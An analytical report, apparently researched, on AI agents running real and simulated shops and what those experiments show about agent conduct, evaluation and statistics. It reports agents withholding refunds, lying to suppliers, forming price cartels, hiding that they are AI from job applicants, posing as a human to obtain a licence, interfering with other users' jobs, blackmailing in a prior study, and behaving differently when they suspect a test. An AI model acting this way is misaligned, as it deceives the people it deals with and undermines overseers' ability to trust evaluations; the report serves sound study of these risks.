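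### What higher stakes do to people

Economists have studied this question in humans for decades. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments in "The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments" (1999). The most common finding was that paying people more for doing well did not change their average performance. Higher pay did help in some tasks, typically those where more effort leads to better judgment. It also tended to make people less generous. If agents were like people, their conduct with small sums would predict their skill with large sums better than it would predict their generosity.

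The clearest evidence on kindness and fairness comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. People often reject stingy offers, giving up money to punish unfairness. Steffen Andersen and colleagues, in "Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games" (2011), ran the game in villages in northeast India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. At the lowest stakes, people rejected unfair offers about as often as in earlier studies. At the highest stakes, only one person out of 24 did. A researcher who had seen only the 20-rupee games would have badly overestimated how much money people will give up to punish unfairness.

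By analogy, an agent that gives away chips might hold firm on a million-dollar contract. But the villagers became less willing to reject offers because they wanted money that could have changed their lives. An agent doesn't keep the profit, so it doesn't have that reason to treat a large sum differently from a small one. It might handle the contract the same way it handled the chips. It might also be more careful with large sums, because it learned from text written by people who are, or because its developers trained it to be.

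### No fraud in 3,000 sales

Even if stakes made no difference, a small shop would make too few sales to rule out rare misconduct. By August 2025, Andon Labs' seven vending machines had sold a little over $14,000 worth of goods in total. At an average of $5 a sale, that is about 2,800 sales. Even if an auditor checked 3,000 such sales and found no fraud, the agent might still commit fraud at a rate too low to show up in that sample.

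If each sale independently has a probability p of being fraudulent, the chance of finding none in n sales is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit with 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an audit of 3,000 sales finds no fraud, the statistical rule of three puts the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the fraud rate at about 1 in 1,000. An agent that commits fraud at that rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing the audit with a clean record, and over ten million transactions it would commit about 10,000 frauds. The audit can't establish that the true rate is zero, though it might be.

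The rule also assumes that the sales are independent, but sales by one agent share a model, a prompt and a memory. A single bad decision, such as holding the "Happy Hour", can therefore affect many of them. A long run of honest sales may similarly come from a single policy that the agent has had no reason to reconsider.

Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be about as informative:

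effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of sales per agent, and ρ measures how similar one agent's sales are to each other, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For six agents making 500 sales each, the results are roughly as follows.

| ρ | Effective number of sales | Highest fraud rate consistent with none found | Frauds in ten million transactions at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
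| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| 0.1 | 59 | 5% | 500,000 |
| 1 | 6 | 39% | 3.9 million |

(The last row uses the exact formula because the rule of three is inaccurate for such small samples.) Outsiders can't estimate ρ from what the operators have published, but even a value of 0.01 makes the limit six times as high.

More sales by the same agents would help little. If the six agents made 5,000 sales each and ρ were 0.1, the effective number would rise only from 59 to about 60. Adding agents would help more, as long as they were not all copies of the same one. The formula applies only if future transactions are like past ones, so if an agent behaves differently when millions are at stake, no number of $5 sales can reveal that.

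### Many agents at once

The factor 1 + (m − 1) × ρ also matters when many companies use similar agents. If 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of a serious agent failure in a given month, an average of ten will fail each month. If the failures are independent, the number will usually be within about three of that average. If ρ between the companies is 0.1, the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 32, so some months will have far more failures than a regulator or an insurer would expect from the average. If ρ is 1, all 1,000 companies fail together in an average of one month out of 100, and none fail in the other 99. Results from one shop could at best be used to estimate the 1 percent failure rate, not the correlation between companies.

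*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows that the behavior of individual agents may reveal little about a group. Groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between shared resources to complete up to eight jobs. The agents in a group all saw the same number in their prompts in one condition and different numbers in another. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts and differed only in how the researchers distributed them among the groups.

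With a model called Sol, agents requested the resource labeled A almost equally often whether the members of a group saw the same number or different ones, 160 times out of 216 in one condition and 158 in the other. But the groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when their members saw the same number and 7.25 when they saw different ones. Agents with the same input tended to make the same choice and get in each other's way. Testing the agents one at a time would have shown practically no difference between the conditions.

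Agents that work for different people can also coordinate badly. Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. They chose tasks that current models can do individually, so that a poor result would reflect bad coordination rather than a lack of skill. In one simulation, between four and sixteen researchers shared a limited budget for running AI models overnight. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent when the agents could message each other and 7 percent when they couldn't.

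Agents in larger teams were also more passive. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen, a Chinese model, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so judging them by total score alone would have rewarded it. This behavior can't occur in a shop with one agent and one owner, because there are no other users' jobs to interfere with.

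The researchers could fix some of these failures. In a simulated clinic, three added instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the 84.3 percent for a single agent. This would be harder in a real market, where agents belong to competing companies and no one can instruct them all. A weakness of the simulations is that other AI models judged whether an agent had obtained consent, and nobody checked those judgments against human ones, though the overall scores don't depend on them.

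A single shop is also too small to affect market prices. When the café's agent orders too much bread, the price of flour in Stockholm stays the same. If thousands of purchasing agents made the same mistake on the same morning, prices would move, and the agents would then react to the new prices.

### From vending machines to Walmart

Petersson makes the boldest extrapolation from the shops, estimating that AI could replace a business's human staff in zero years for vending, perhaps two for Walmart and five for health care. According to Lichtenberg, he sees regulation and physical unpredictability as the obstacles, not a lack of intelligence.

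At the conference where he gave this timeline, he also said that AI does better at simpler operations. He called vending one of the best businesses for AI and admitted that cafés and stores were messier, joking that there was "no API for a coffee maker", meaning no standard way for software to operate one. This supports the order of his timeline but not its dates. The same company's agents made a profit on an office vending machine, then lost money running a boutique and a café. Even a shop with a handful of employees is still far smaller than a company with about two million.

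Petersson's purchasing agent also lost track of orders when it had dozens of requests at once, and Walmart handles far more. Models are improving quickly, and newer ones may well overcome this problem within two years. But the forecast would then rest on how fast models improve, with little evidence from the shops.

His list of obstacles also leaves out how much money is at stake. The largest budget in any of these shops was $100,000, and Walmart sells more than that about every five seconds. Andon Labs could review a strange order before it went out and write off the loss if it missed one. A company that replaced all its staff, including reviewers, with an agent would have to rely on the agent's own restraint, which the shops have hardly tested.

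Petersson suggested that large companies build a "shadow copy", letting an AI run a parallel version of the business to see where the AI fails. This would be a much better test of skill than another café, because the agent would face a large company's real volume of decisions, but it would be a weaker test of aims. If the company doesn't carry out the agent's decisions, suppliers can't offer the agent anything in return for a bad contract, and the agent never controls the money it appears to be spending.

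## Why do simulated shopkeepers cheat when the office shopkeeper gave discounts?

Andon Labs built a simulated vending machine before it gave a language model a real fridge to run. In a later version of the simulation, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, promised a refund it never paid, lied to suppliers and organized a price cartel. The agents in Anthropic's office had nearly the opposite fault, handing out discounts, store credit and free tungsten cubes. All of these agents ran on Claude models in Andon Labs' software and were told to make a profit. Someone forecasting how a future purchasing agent will treat people could therefore support almost any answer by citing only one of the two settings.

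### How the simulation works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original version of the simulation. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, which has four rows of three slots. It can search the web, write emails, check its balance and take notes. A helper agent does the simulated physical work, such as restocking the machine and collecting cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what has sold. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

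To get stock, the agent looks up wholesalers and emails them. A language model writes the replies, using facts about the real company that it finds on the web. The customers are only arithmetic. For each product, a model chooses a reference price r, a normal number of daily sales and an elasticity e, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If p is the price the agent sets, daily sales are roughly

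sales = normal sales × [1 + e × (p − r) / r] × other factors + noise

Sales also depend on the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products. Because an equation determines sales, the simulated customers cannot ask for a discount. Suppose that a soda has a reference price of $2, normal sales of 10 cans and an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.40, which is 20 percent above the reference price, sales fall by 30 percent to 7 cans.

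The original Vending-Bench scored agents on their net worth, including unsold stock. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and counts only the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five runs. The new version also adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Models now typically survive the whole year, which takes thousands of messages.

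In the Arena version, four agents each run a machine, buy from the same suppliers and can email one another. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so an agent that charges $2.50 for a soda loses most of its sales to one that charges $2.40, which then loses them to one that charges $2.30. All four would make more money if they agreed to stop undercutting each other, and the simulation doesn't prevent them from doing so.

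### What Opus 4.6 did

In the best-known case, the agent had promised $3.50 to a simulated customer called Bonnie. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report for Opus 4.6, reproduces the agent's reasoning. The agent considered telling Bonnie that the payment was on its way, rejected this as dishonest, and considered not answering her at all. It then decided to pay, but changed its mind because "every dollar matters". Petersson told Latent Space that it never paid. According to Claude World, a website that summarized Andon Labs' findings, the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" in its review of the year as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

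The agent also told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month and bought only from them. It had bought from other suppliers, and it placed only one more order with this one. The lie got it a 40 percent price cut. In other negotiations it made up competing offers. In the Arena, it asked its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. The business magazine Inc. reports that it also steered them toward expensive suppliers and kept the cheap ones to itself.

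Andon Labs wasn't looking for any of this. Petersson said the company routinely asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search the transcripts for anything worth tweeting about, and the results with earlier models had usually been disappointing.

Most of this misconduct could not have happened in Anthropic's office. The office shop had no rivals to fix prices with, and Andon Labs was posing as its wholesaler. Refunds allow the fairest comparison, since customers in both places wanted their money back. Refunds tripled in the office shop's second phase, whereas the simulated agent made an effort to avoid paying a $3.50 refund.

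The two failures also suggest different aims. The office agents neglected the profit goal to please people, whereas Opus 4.6 gave up honesty to pursue it. A sensible owner wouldn't want either, but only the office agents disobeyed the stated goal.

### A different model

The simplest explanation is that the shopkeepers were different models. The office shop ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and later on Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, all older than Opus 4.6.

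Older models behaved differently in the simulation. In the original Vending-Bench, they mostly failed because they got confused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once believed it had closed the business, saw that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. Sonnet 4.5 was more competent and still honest, at least in the passages Andon Labs has published. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Sonnet 4.5's reasoning that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models that ran the generous office shop, so being in a simulation is evidently not enough to make a model cheat.

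Petersson said that OpenAI's and Google's recent models almost never behaved like Opus 4.6, although he added that they might just be better at hiding it. Andon Labs gives every model the same prompt and simple scaffold, so this difference must also come from the models.

The cheating probably comes from training. Petersson said in his 2026 talk *Vending-Bench* that before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic had removed a part of the training meant to teach business skills. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but found none of the lying about refunds or other deception it had seen in the models just before. Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In his review *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also links the model's weakness in adversarial situations to the missing training, which he thinks Anthropic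 dropped to avoid dishonesty.

If that is right, the training that taught Claude to resist being cheated may also have taught it to cheat. That would explain much of the contrast, since the office agents were both gullible and fairly honest about money. But Anthropic changed other things between the two Opus models, and nobody outside the company can compare versions that differ only in this training.

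To separate the model from the setting, we would need to see the same models in both.

| Claude model | In the simulation | In a real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | rejected collusion on ethical grounds | gave refunds and credit in Anthropic's office |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | deceived others and formed price cartels | ran Andon Market, where the agent did not tell some job applicants it was an AI |

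The bottom right cell matters most but contains very little. Petersson's slides show that Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 ran the boutique in turn until late June. By then the boutique had made 512 sales, with human staff at the counter and no rival agents to collude with. Reporters haven't described the agent withholding refunds, but it may have had few chances to do so.

### An instruction to win

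The simulated agents also had a more aggressive prompt. According to Anthropic's report, the agent was "expected to do what it takes to maximize profits" and would be judged solely on its bank balance at the end of the year. People often quote the prompt as "whatever it takes", which is a little stronger. The published part of the office shop's prompt also included an instruction to make profits, but nothing about being judged on them alone.

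Anthropic said such phrases were unusually direct in inviting single-minded optimization. It wasn't certain how much they had contributed, but it advised developers to be more careful about this sort of language with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models.

Andon Labs has varied the prompt for some models. Petersson told Latent Space that the misconduct stopped when the prompt stated that the agent would be scored only on how ethical it was, not on money. Between the two extremes, milder wording made the agents less aggressive. He gave no figures and didn't name the models. Still, this is some of the best evidence on the question, because the experimenters changed only the wording of the prompt.

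People disagree about what the result shows, but one view is that Claude was following instructions, since its prompt called for ruthlessness. An agent told to care only about its balance might reasonably conclude that its operator considers refunds to imaginary people a waste of money.

On the other view, "do what it takes" is an ordinary thing for a boss to say. A sales manager who says it usually wants people to work hard, and would be horrified to find they had invented quotes and set up a cartel. Petersson expects many companies to write aggressive prompts, and he isn't convinced that models should do bad things just because they're told to. Results from other developers' models also support him. Those models mostly didn't cheat when given the same prompt, so the wording can't have forced Opus 4.6 to cheat.

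The prompt probably made cheating more common, but Opus 4.6 was also more likely than other models to treat the prompt as permission to cheat. That tendency matters for future agents because their owners will mostly want profit and will often say so bluntly.

In the office, though, a strong instruction to make money didn't produce a ruthless agent. Seymour Cash, the shop's "CEO", had that instruction and still approved most requests for leniency. Either the older models behind Cash were less inclined to cut corners, or the constant talk about customers' troubles weakened the instruction's effect.

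Both behaviors could come from a single tendency of the agent to satisfy the most insistent demands it receives. In the office, those came from customers, who wrote to it all day, so it would give discounts. In the simulation, the most insistent demand was the prompt's statement about how the agent would be judged, so it would withhold refunds. This explanation is speculative, and it doesn't account for Sonnet 4.5 turning down collusion in the simulation, but it is a reason not to assume that generosity and cheating come from opposite aims.

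### Customers who give up

Bonnie could send emails, but she was a much weaker opponent than the people in Anthropic's office. The agent predicted that she would "probably give up" if it ignored her. Andon Labs' real customers made their requests over Slack, and some argued for dozens of messages. They could also bring in colleagues, appeal to fairness and come back the next day.

The simulation also gave the agent a reason to be curt, because every email used up part of its limited year. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6 was right to treat this use of time as an important strategic factor. The office agent had no such clock, so it wasn't tracking any time lost to a long conversation about someone's difficult situation.

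Opus 4.6's reasoning suggests that pressure would have made some difference. It came close to paying Bonnie because it thought further emails from her would take up time worth more than $3.50. A customer who wrote every day might well have got her money. An experimenter could easily check this by sending the same refund request once to some copies of the agent and ten times to others, but Andon Labs hasn't published such a test.

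Weak social pressure explains the lies to suppliers less convincingly. Simulated suppliers answer in full sentences and negotiate much as people do, but Opus 4.6 still lied to them. The office agent was not especially polite to its supplier, Andon Labs, either. It quarreled with the company over someone who did not exist.

### Test recognition

A model may also behave differently because it thinks it is in a test or simulation. Andon Labs thought Opus 4.6 probably knew its vending business was simulated, according to Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). The AI ethicist Henry Shevlin told Sky News that models now have "a pretty good grasp on what's going on", including when someone is training or testing them.

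Newer models have written that they are in a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reasons that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 wrote, before agreeing to raise prices, that "price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim". Andon Labs takes this as the reasoning of a model that believes its actions affect no real people. But Opus 4.8's remark is about what the rules permit, and a model can consider that even when real money is at stake.

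In a more direct test that Backlund described to Latent Space, Andon Labs told the agent in its prompt that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. The agent behaved even worse. This is evidence that such a belief causes misconduct rather than merely accompanying it. But the agent might also have taken the statement as permission, since there is little reason to tell an agent that its actions are harmless unless harmful-looking actions are acceptable.

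An earlier experiment found a difference in the opposite direction. In Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), models handled email for a fictional company and learned that it planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only about 7 percent of those in which it said it was being tested. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

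The results are compatible because recognizing a test can change a model's behavior in opposite ways. A model may be more careful if the test suggests that somebody is watching and will disapprove of bad behavior, and less careful if it suggests that nobody can get hurt. A blackmail scenario looks like an ethics exam, while Vending-Bench looks like a game with a high score. So we can't correct for test recognition by assuming that it always makes models look better or always makes them look worse.

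It is also hard to tell when a model recognizes a test, because it may not mention it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published the results. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with about 11 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Yet when testers showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for Sonnet 4.5, 72 percent for Opus 4.5, and 50 percent for random guessing.

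By contrast, Apollo Research, which also tests models for Anthropic, saw so much open talk of being evaluated from early versions of Opus 4.6 that it declined to give a formal assessment. Models evidently mention being tested more often in some tests than in others.

Simple arithmetic shows how much uncertainty this creates. Let r be the share of simulated runs in which a model cheats, and q the share in which it believes that it is in a test. Then

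r = q × c(test) + (1 − q) × c(real)

where c(test) and c(real) are its rates of cheating when it believes the situation is a test and when it believes it is real. Suppose that a model cheats in 40 percent of runs and suspects a test in 80 percent of them. If it cheats in half of the runs where it suspects a test, those account for all of the cheating, and c(real) is zero. If it cheats in a quarter of them, c(real) has to be 100 percent. The same result therefore fits a model that never cheats people it believes to be real and a model that always does. To narrow the range, evaluators need to know which runs the model thought were tests, and what a model writes down is an unreliable guide to that.

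### Does cheating in a game count?

Petersson has a thought experiment based on Grand Theft Auto, a video game in which players can kill pedestrians. Nobody worries much about a player who does so, because people can tell the game from real life. If models can also tell a simulation from real life, a price cartel in Vending-Bench is little cause for alarm.

Poker is an imperfect comparison because poker players have all agreed to be bluffed. The part of Vending-Bench's prompt that Anthropic quotes sets profit as the goal and contains no statement that lying is part of the game. Opus 4.8 looked for a rule against price coordination, found none, and concluded on its own that it was allowed.

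Petersson himself wouldn't bet that models can always tell a simulation from the real world, and they have already confused the two. Anthropic reports that in one set of cybersecurity evaluations, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access when it was connected to the open internet, and four incidents resulted. An agent that behaves well only when it thinks people are real could therefore harm real people if it mistakes them for simulated ones.

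Correcting the mistake doesn't necessarily help either. In October 2026, AISI (2026) published an investigation of Claude Mythos 5, which had attacked real people's software during a test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that telling the model its target was a real person did not make it attack less often. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

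Their advice seems sound for Fable 5 too, because it didn't act like a player who thinks nothing matters. Early in one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in that run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It would not have needed a cover story if it had been colluding because the shop was simulated.

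Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, although the insurer was as imaginary as the customers. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids deceptions that are easy to detect, such as outright fraud, but still uses softer ones. A less sinister possibility is that developers train models heavily to refuse anything called "fraud" and much less heavily to keep promises about small refunds. Both accounts predict the refusals seen here, but only the second predicts that the model would also refuse to commit insurance fraud that nobody could detect.

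Good conduct in the simulation can be just as hard to interpret. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest plan, it usually seemed to be avoiding a penalty, whereas Sonnet 4.5 cited ethics. Opus 4.8 once skipped a deal because it was "risky and probably against the rules". An agent that behaves well to avoid penalties might collude as soon as it found a market where nobody enforced the rules.

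The simulation shows that Opus 4.6, in this scaffold and with this prompt, could plan a deception for profit and carry it out without anyone asking it to lie. This is evidence against any claim that the model is honest under all conditions. None of the published runs measures how often the same model would cheat someone it believed to be real. In the passage about Bonnie, the agent called its own plan dishonest and didn't mention a simulation, but it may still have suspected one, since AISI's results show that a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

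### Lies in real shops

Agents in the real shops sometimes misled people, so the contrast between honest shops and dishonest simulations is also too simple. Checking whether an agent had access to the truth and whether it stood to gain from the falsehood helps distinguish deception from error.

Andon Market's hiring is the clearest case of deception, since the agent knew it was an AI and hid this from some applicants to improve its chances of hiring them. The agent interviewed people by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes (The Next Web, *The AI store manager fired its first human*), so applicants had little time to become suspicious.

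Its claims to reporters are harder to classify. In an interview with Sherwood News, it called itself "the AI owner of Andon Market" and said that it owned and operated the store. This is false because the business belongs to Andon Labs, which employs the staff. The agent knew some of the relevant facts, since it mentioned advisers at Andon Labs in the same answer. But it is hard to see what it would gain by lying, and it may have been repeating what its operators had told it. The office shop's operators, for example, told Claudius in its prompt that it owned a vending machine. If the boutique's prompt has a similar line, the false statement came from the operators.

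The agent also told Sherwood News that the store stocked tea. A wrong answer about stock would most likely be an error, because an agent working from its order records can easily list goods that never arrived or have sold out. It would look more like a lie if the agent had just checked the shelves, or if it repeated the claim after a reporter pointed out that there was no tea.

By the same standard, the office agent made an error when it claimed to have signed a contract at the Simpsons' address. It gained nothing from the story and seems to have taken it seriously enough to alarm the security staff. The model running another of Andon Labs' machines came closer to deception when it invented a pricing team, since it had noted in its reasoning that it had no real names to give.

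The café in Stockholm also weakens the contrast between simulated and real shops. The agent there deceived a public authority by posing as an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol license. It ran on Google's Gemini, one of the model families that Petersson says almost never cheated in the Vending-Bench simulation.

These cases show that dealing with real people isn't enough to stop an agent from deceiving someone when that would help with its task, though they don't show that the real shops were as dishonest as the simulation. The office agents' lies mostly pleased the listener or protected an earlier claim, but the boutique and café agents told at least two lies that served the business, as most of Opus 4.6's did.

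### Can a real shop look like a test?

Andon Labs moved into real shops partly because agents in simulations can recognize that they are being tested. Backlund told Latent Space that this was why the company ran the shops. The customers there are real, so an agent that dismisses one as imaginary is mistaken.

A model can still misjudge whether its situation is real. Backlund pointed out that developers train models in many simulations and often tell them that the simulations are real. A model that has learned to distrust this claim might also distrust it when it is true. The office shop gave its agent some grounds for doubt, because the agent noticed some of its operators' deceptions. If an agent discovers that its supplier is fake, it can reasonably wonder whether its customers are fake too.

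Asking the agent whether it is in a simulation doesn't help much. During his talk, Petersson asked this of the agent in a simulated copy of the San Francisco boutique, which included the real shop's history. It answered that it was running a real store on Union Street. If the agent in the real shop would give the same answer, we can't use it to tell which shop an agent is in. The exchange also shows that a simulation doesn't have to look artificial. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes another simulation, which none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use.

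In a real shop, too, the agent has signs that it is being watched. The boutique's agent gives interviews, and a post in its name discusses customers who come because they are curious about an AI. It can almost certainly detect that people are observing an experiment. If it behaves well, the reason may be that real people could get hurt, or that a reporter is in the store. The second reason would not apply to a purchasing agent working unobserved in a company's back office.

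Newer models may also know about these experiments from their training data. Anthropic says it trained Opus 4.6 on public web pages dating up to May 2025. The Vending-Bench paper came out that February and attracted wide attention around Easter, so those pages could have included descriptions of the simulation. Anthropic first wrote publicly about the office shop in June, a month after the cutoff for web pages. Opus 4.6 could still know about the shop, because Anthropic also trained it on internal data and on conversations with users who had agreed to this.

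Models with later training data don't have this gap in dates, but Anthropic and Andon Labs haven't reported whether those models recognize the office shop. An easy test would be to ask a model, with web search off, what happened when Claude ran a vending machine. In a working shop, search is usually on, so an agent can look up its own name and read about itself even if its training data didn't mention the shop. After reading about the tungsten cubes, it might treat an odd request as another prank or part of an experiment, even if the customer really wants a cube.

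## How long does a result hold when models are replaced every few months?

The agent that sold tungsten cubes at a loss ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model that Anthropic has since replaced many times. The agent presented itself as a human on 1 April 2025, and Anthropic published its account of the shop about twelve weeks later, when it was already offering Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

For each Claude-run shop, the last column of the table counts the Sonnet, Opus and Fable models released after the shop's last listed model, up to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

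| Shop | Model in charge | When it ran | Early detailed account | Newest Claude model by then | Claude releases since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Sonnet 3.7 | spring 2025 | June 2025 | Opus 4 | at least 15 |
| Office shop, second phase | Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | until late 2025 | December 2025 | Opus 4.5 | at least 11 |
| Newsroom machine | Sonnet 3.7, then 4.5 | November to December 2025 | December 2025 | Opus 4.5 | at least 11 |
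| Andon Market | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | since April 2026 | late April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | at least 4 |

That is a new Claude model about every six weeks. OpenAI has kept a similar pace. GPT-6 Astra arrived a little under two months after the GPT-5.6 models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November. The café's agent, which ran on GPT-5.5 in June, is also several releases behind, and Google has moved on to Gemini 4.

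Some experiments began with models that were already old. The Wall Street Journal's agent ran on a model that was almost nine months old when reporters persuaded the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine.

Andon Market has a different problem, because it went through four models in about three months. The $60,000 balance reported in September was the combined result of at least four models, and nobody has published how much the shop lost under each. Press reports often don't name the model version. The Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) mentions only "Anthropic's Claude model", which in May could have meant Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7.

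### The same test, release by release

Vending-Bench 2, the simulated year of running a vending machine, compares models more fairly than the shops do, because every model starts with the same prompt and $500. Most of the balances below come from the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. The figure for Opus 5.5 is from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and the figure for Fable 5.2 is from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs.

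| Claude model | Results published (2026) | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | $8,018 | lied to suppliers, withheld refunds, formed cartels |
| Opus 4.7 | April | $10,937 | much the same |
| Opus 4.8 | May | under $7,343 | fewer cartels, no other deception found |
| Fable 5 | June | under $7,343 | more cartels, lied to suppliers again |
| Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | invented supplier bids, ignored complaints, formed cartels |
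| Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | no cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| Fable 5.2 | November | $9,628 | suspected suppliers and customers of being part of a test |

(Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were outside the top ten in September, so they must have scored less than the tenth model's $7,343.)

On Andon Labs' leaderboard, $11,182 is Opus 5's average from runs in which it played alone, but some press reports present it as a competition result. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes it to a year of competition, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives it as the highest balance in a contest with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. In the Arena, where the models did compete, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according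 to TechFeed.

Opus 5 broke its agreements with its rivals and narrowly lost to a model that had itself suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. The mix-up makes it look as though Opus 5 won.

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* compared Opus 4.6's simulated profits with the failure of the newsroom machine and described the difference as a major improvement. Opus 4.6 may well be better at running a shop, but this comparison can't establish that, because the newsroom machine had to deal with journalists and the simulation didn't include any.

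### Uneven progress in skill

Opus 5 made $245 more on average than Opus 4.7, which came out about three months earlier. Andon Labs gives their averages as $11,182 ± $2,094 and $10,937 ± $1,181, so another five runs could easily have reversed the order. The two models released between them did much worse, and Opus 5.5 then made less than Opus 5. Fable 5.1, which came out in September, made only $5,422.

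Other developers' models improved more steadily. GPT-6 Sol made one and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the results of xAI's Grok models rose with each release that Andon Labs lists, from $35 for Grok 4.3 to $10,537 for Grok 4.7.

Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the scores, which rises by $822 a month and fits closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). But the line includes only models that set a new record, so it can't go down, and it leaves out the releases that disappointed. Adding $822 a month to Opus 4.6's score from February gives about $14,200 for late September. GPT-6 Sol came close to that with $14,428, while Opus 5.5 missed it by about $5,000. So the line may be a reasonable guide to the best score any company will reach, but it is a poor guide to how a particular company's next model will do.

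General intelligence tests don't predict the score well either. In November, Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a widely cited index of overall ability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In the vending simulation, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484 and Fable 5.2 came twelfth. Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices and paid 40 percent more for the same goods. 新智元 reports that Andon Labs blamed excessive caution for only part of the poor result.

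Part of the unevenness comes from settings. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes to itself before acting, from "Max" to "High". At "Max" it wrote about five times as much, so its context window filled up sooner and the scaffold had to condense its memory more than twice as often. It seems to have lost information about its business as a result. The score at "Max" alone would have led readers to underestimate the model, though even at "High" it did worse than Opus 4.7.

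### Nine cartels against four

Conduct seemed to start improving with Opus 4.8, but twelve days later Andon Labs reported that Fable 5 had partly returned to the earlier behavior. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 started every cartel. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

Andon Labs knew five games were few, so it ran more simulations of other businesses. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs (75 percent) and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12 (33 percent), which seems like a large difference.

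Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows how easily luck could have produced it. Suppose that the two models were equally inclined to form cartels. Cartels appeared in 13 of the 24 runs, and there are 2,496,144 ways to choose which 13 runs those are. In 248,448 of them, the split between the models is at least as uneven as 9 to 4 in one direction or the other, so

p = 248,448 / 2,496,144 ≈ 0.10

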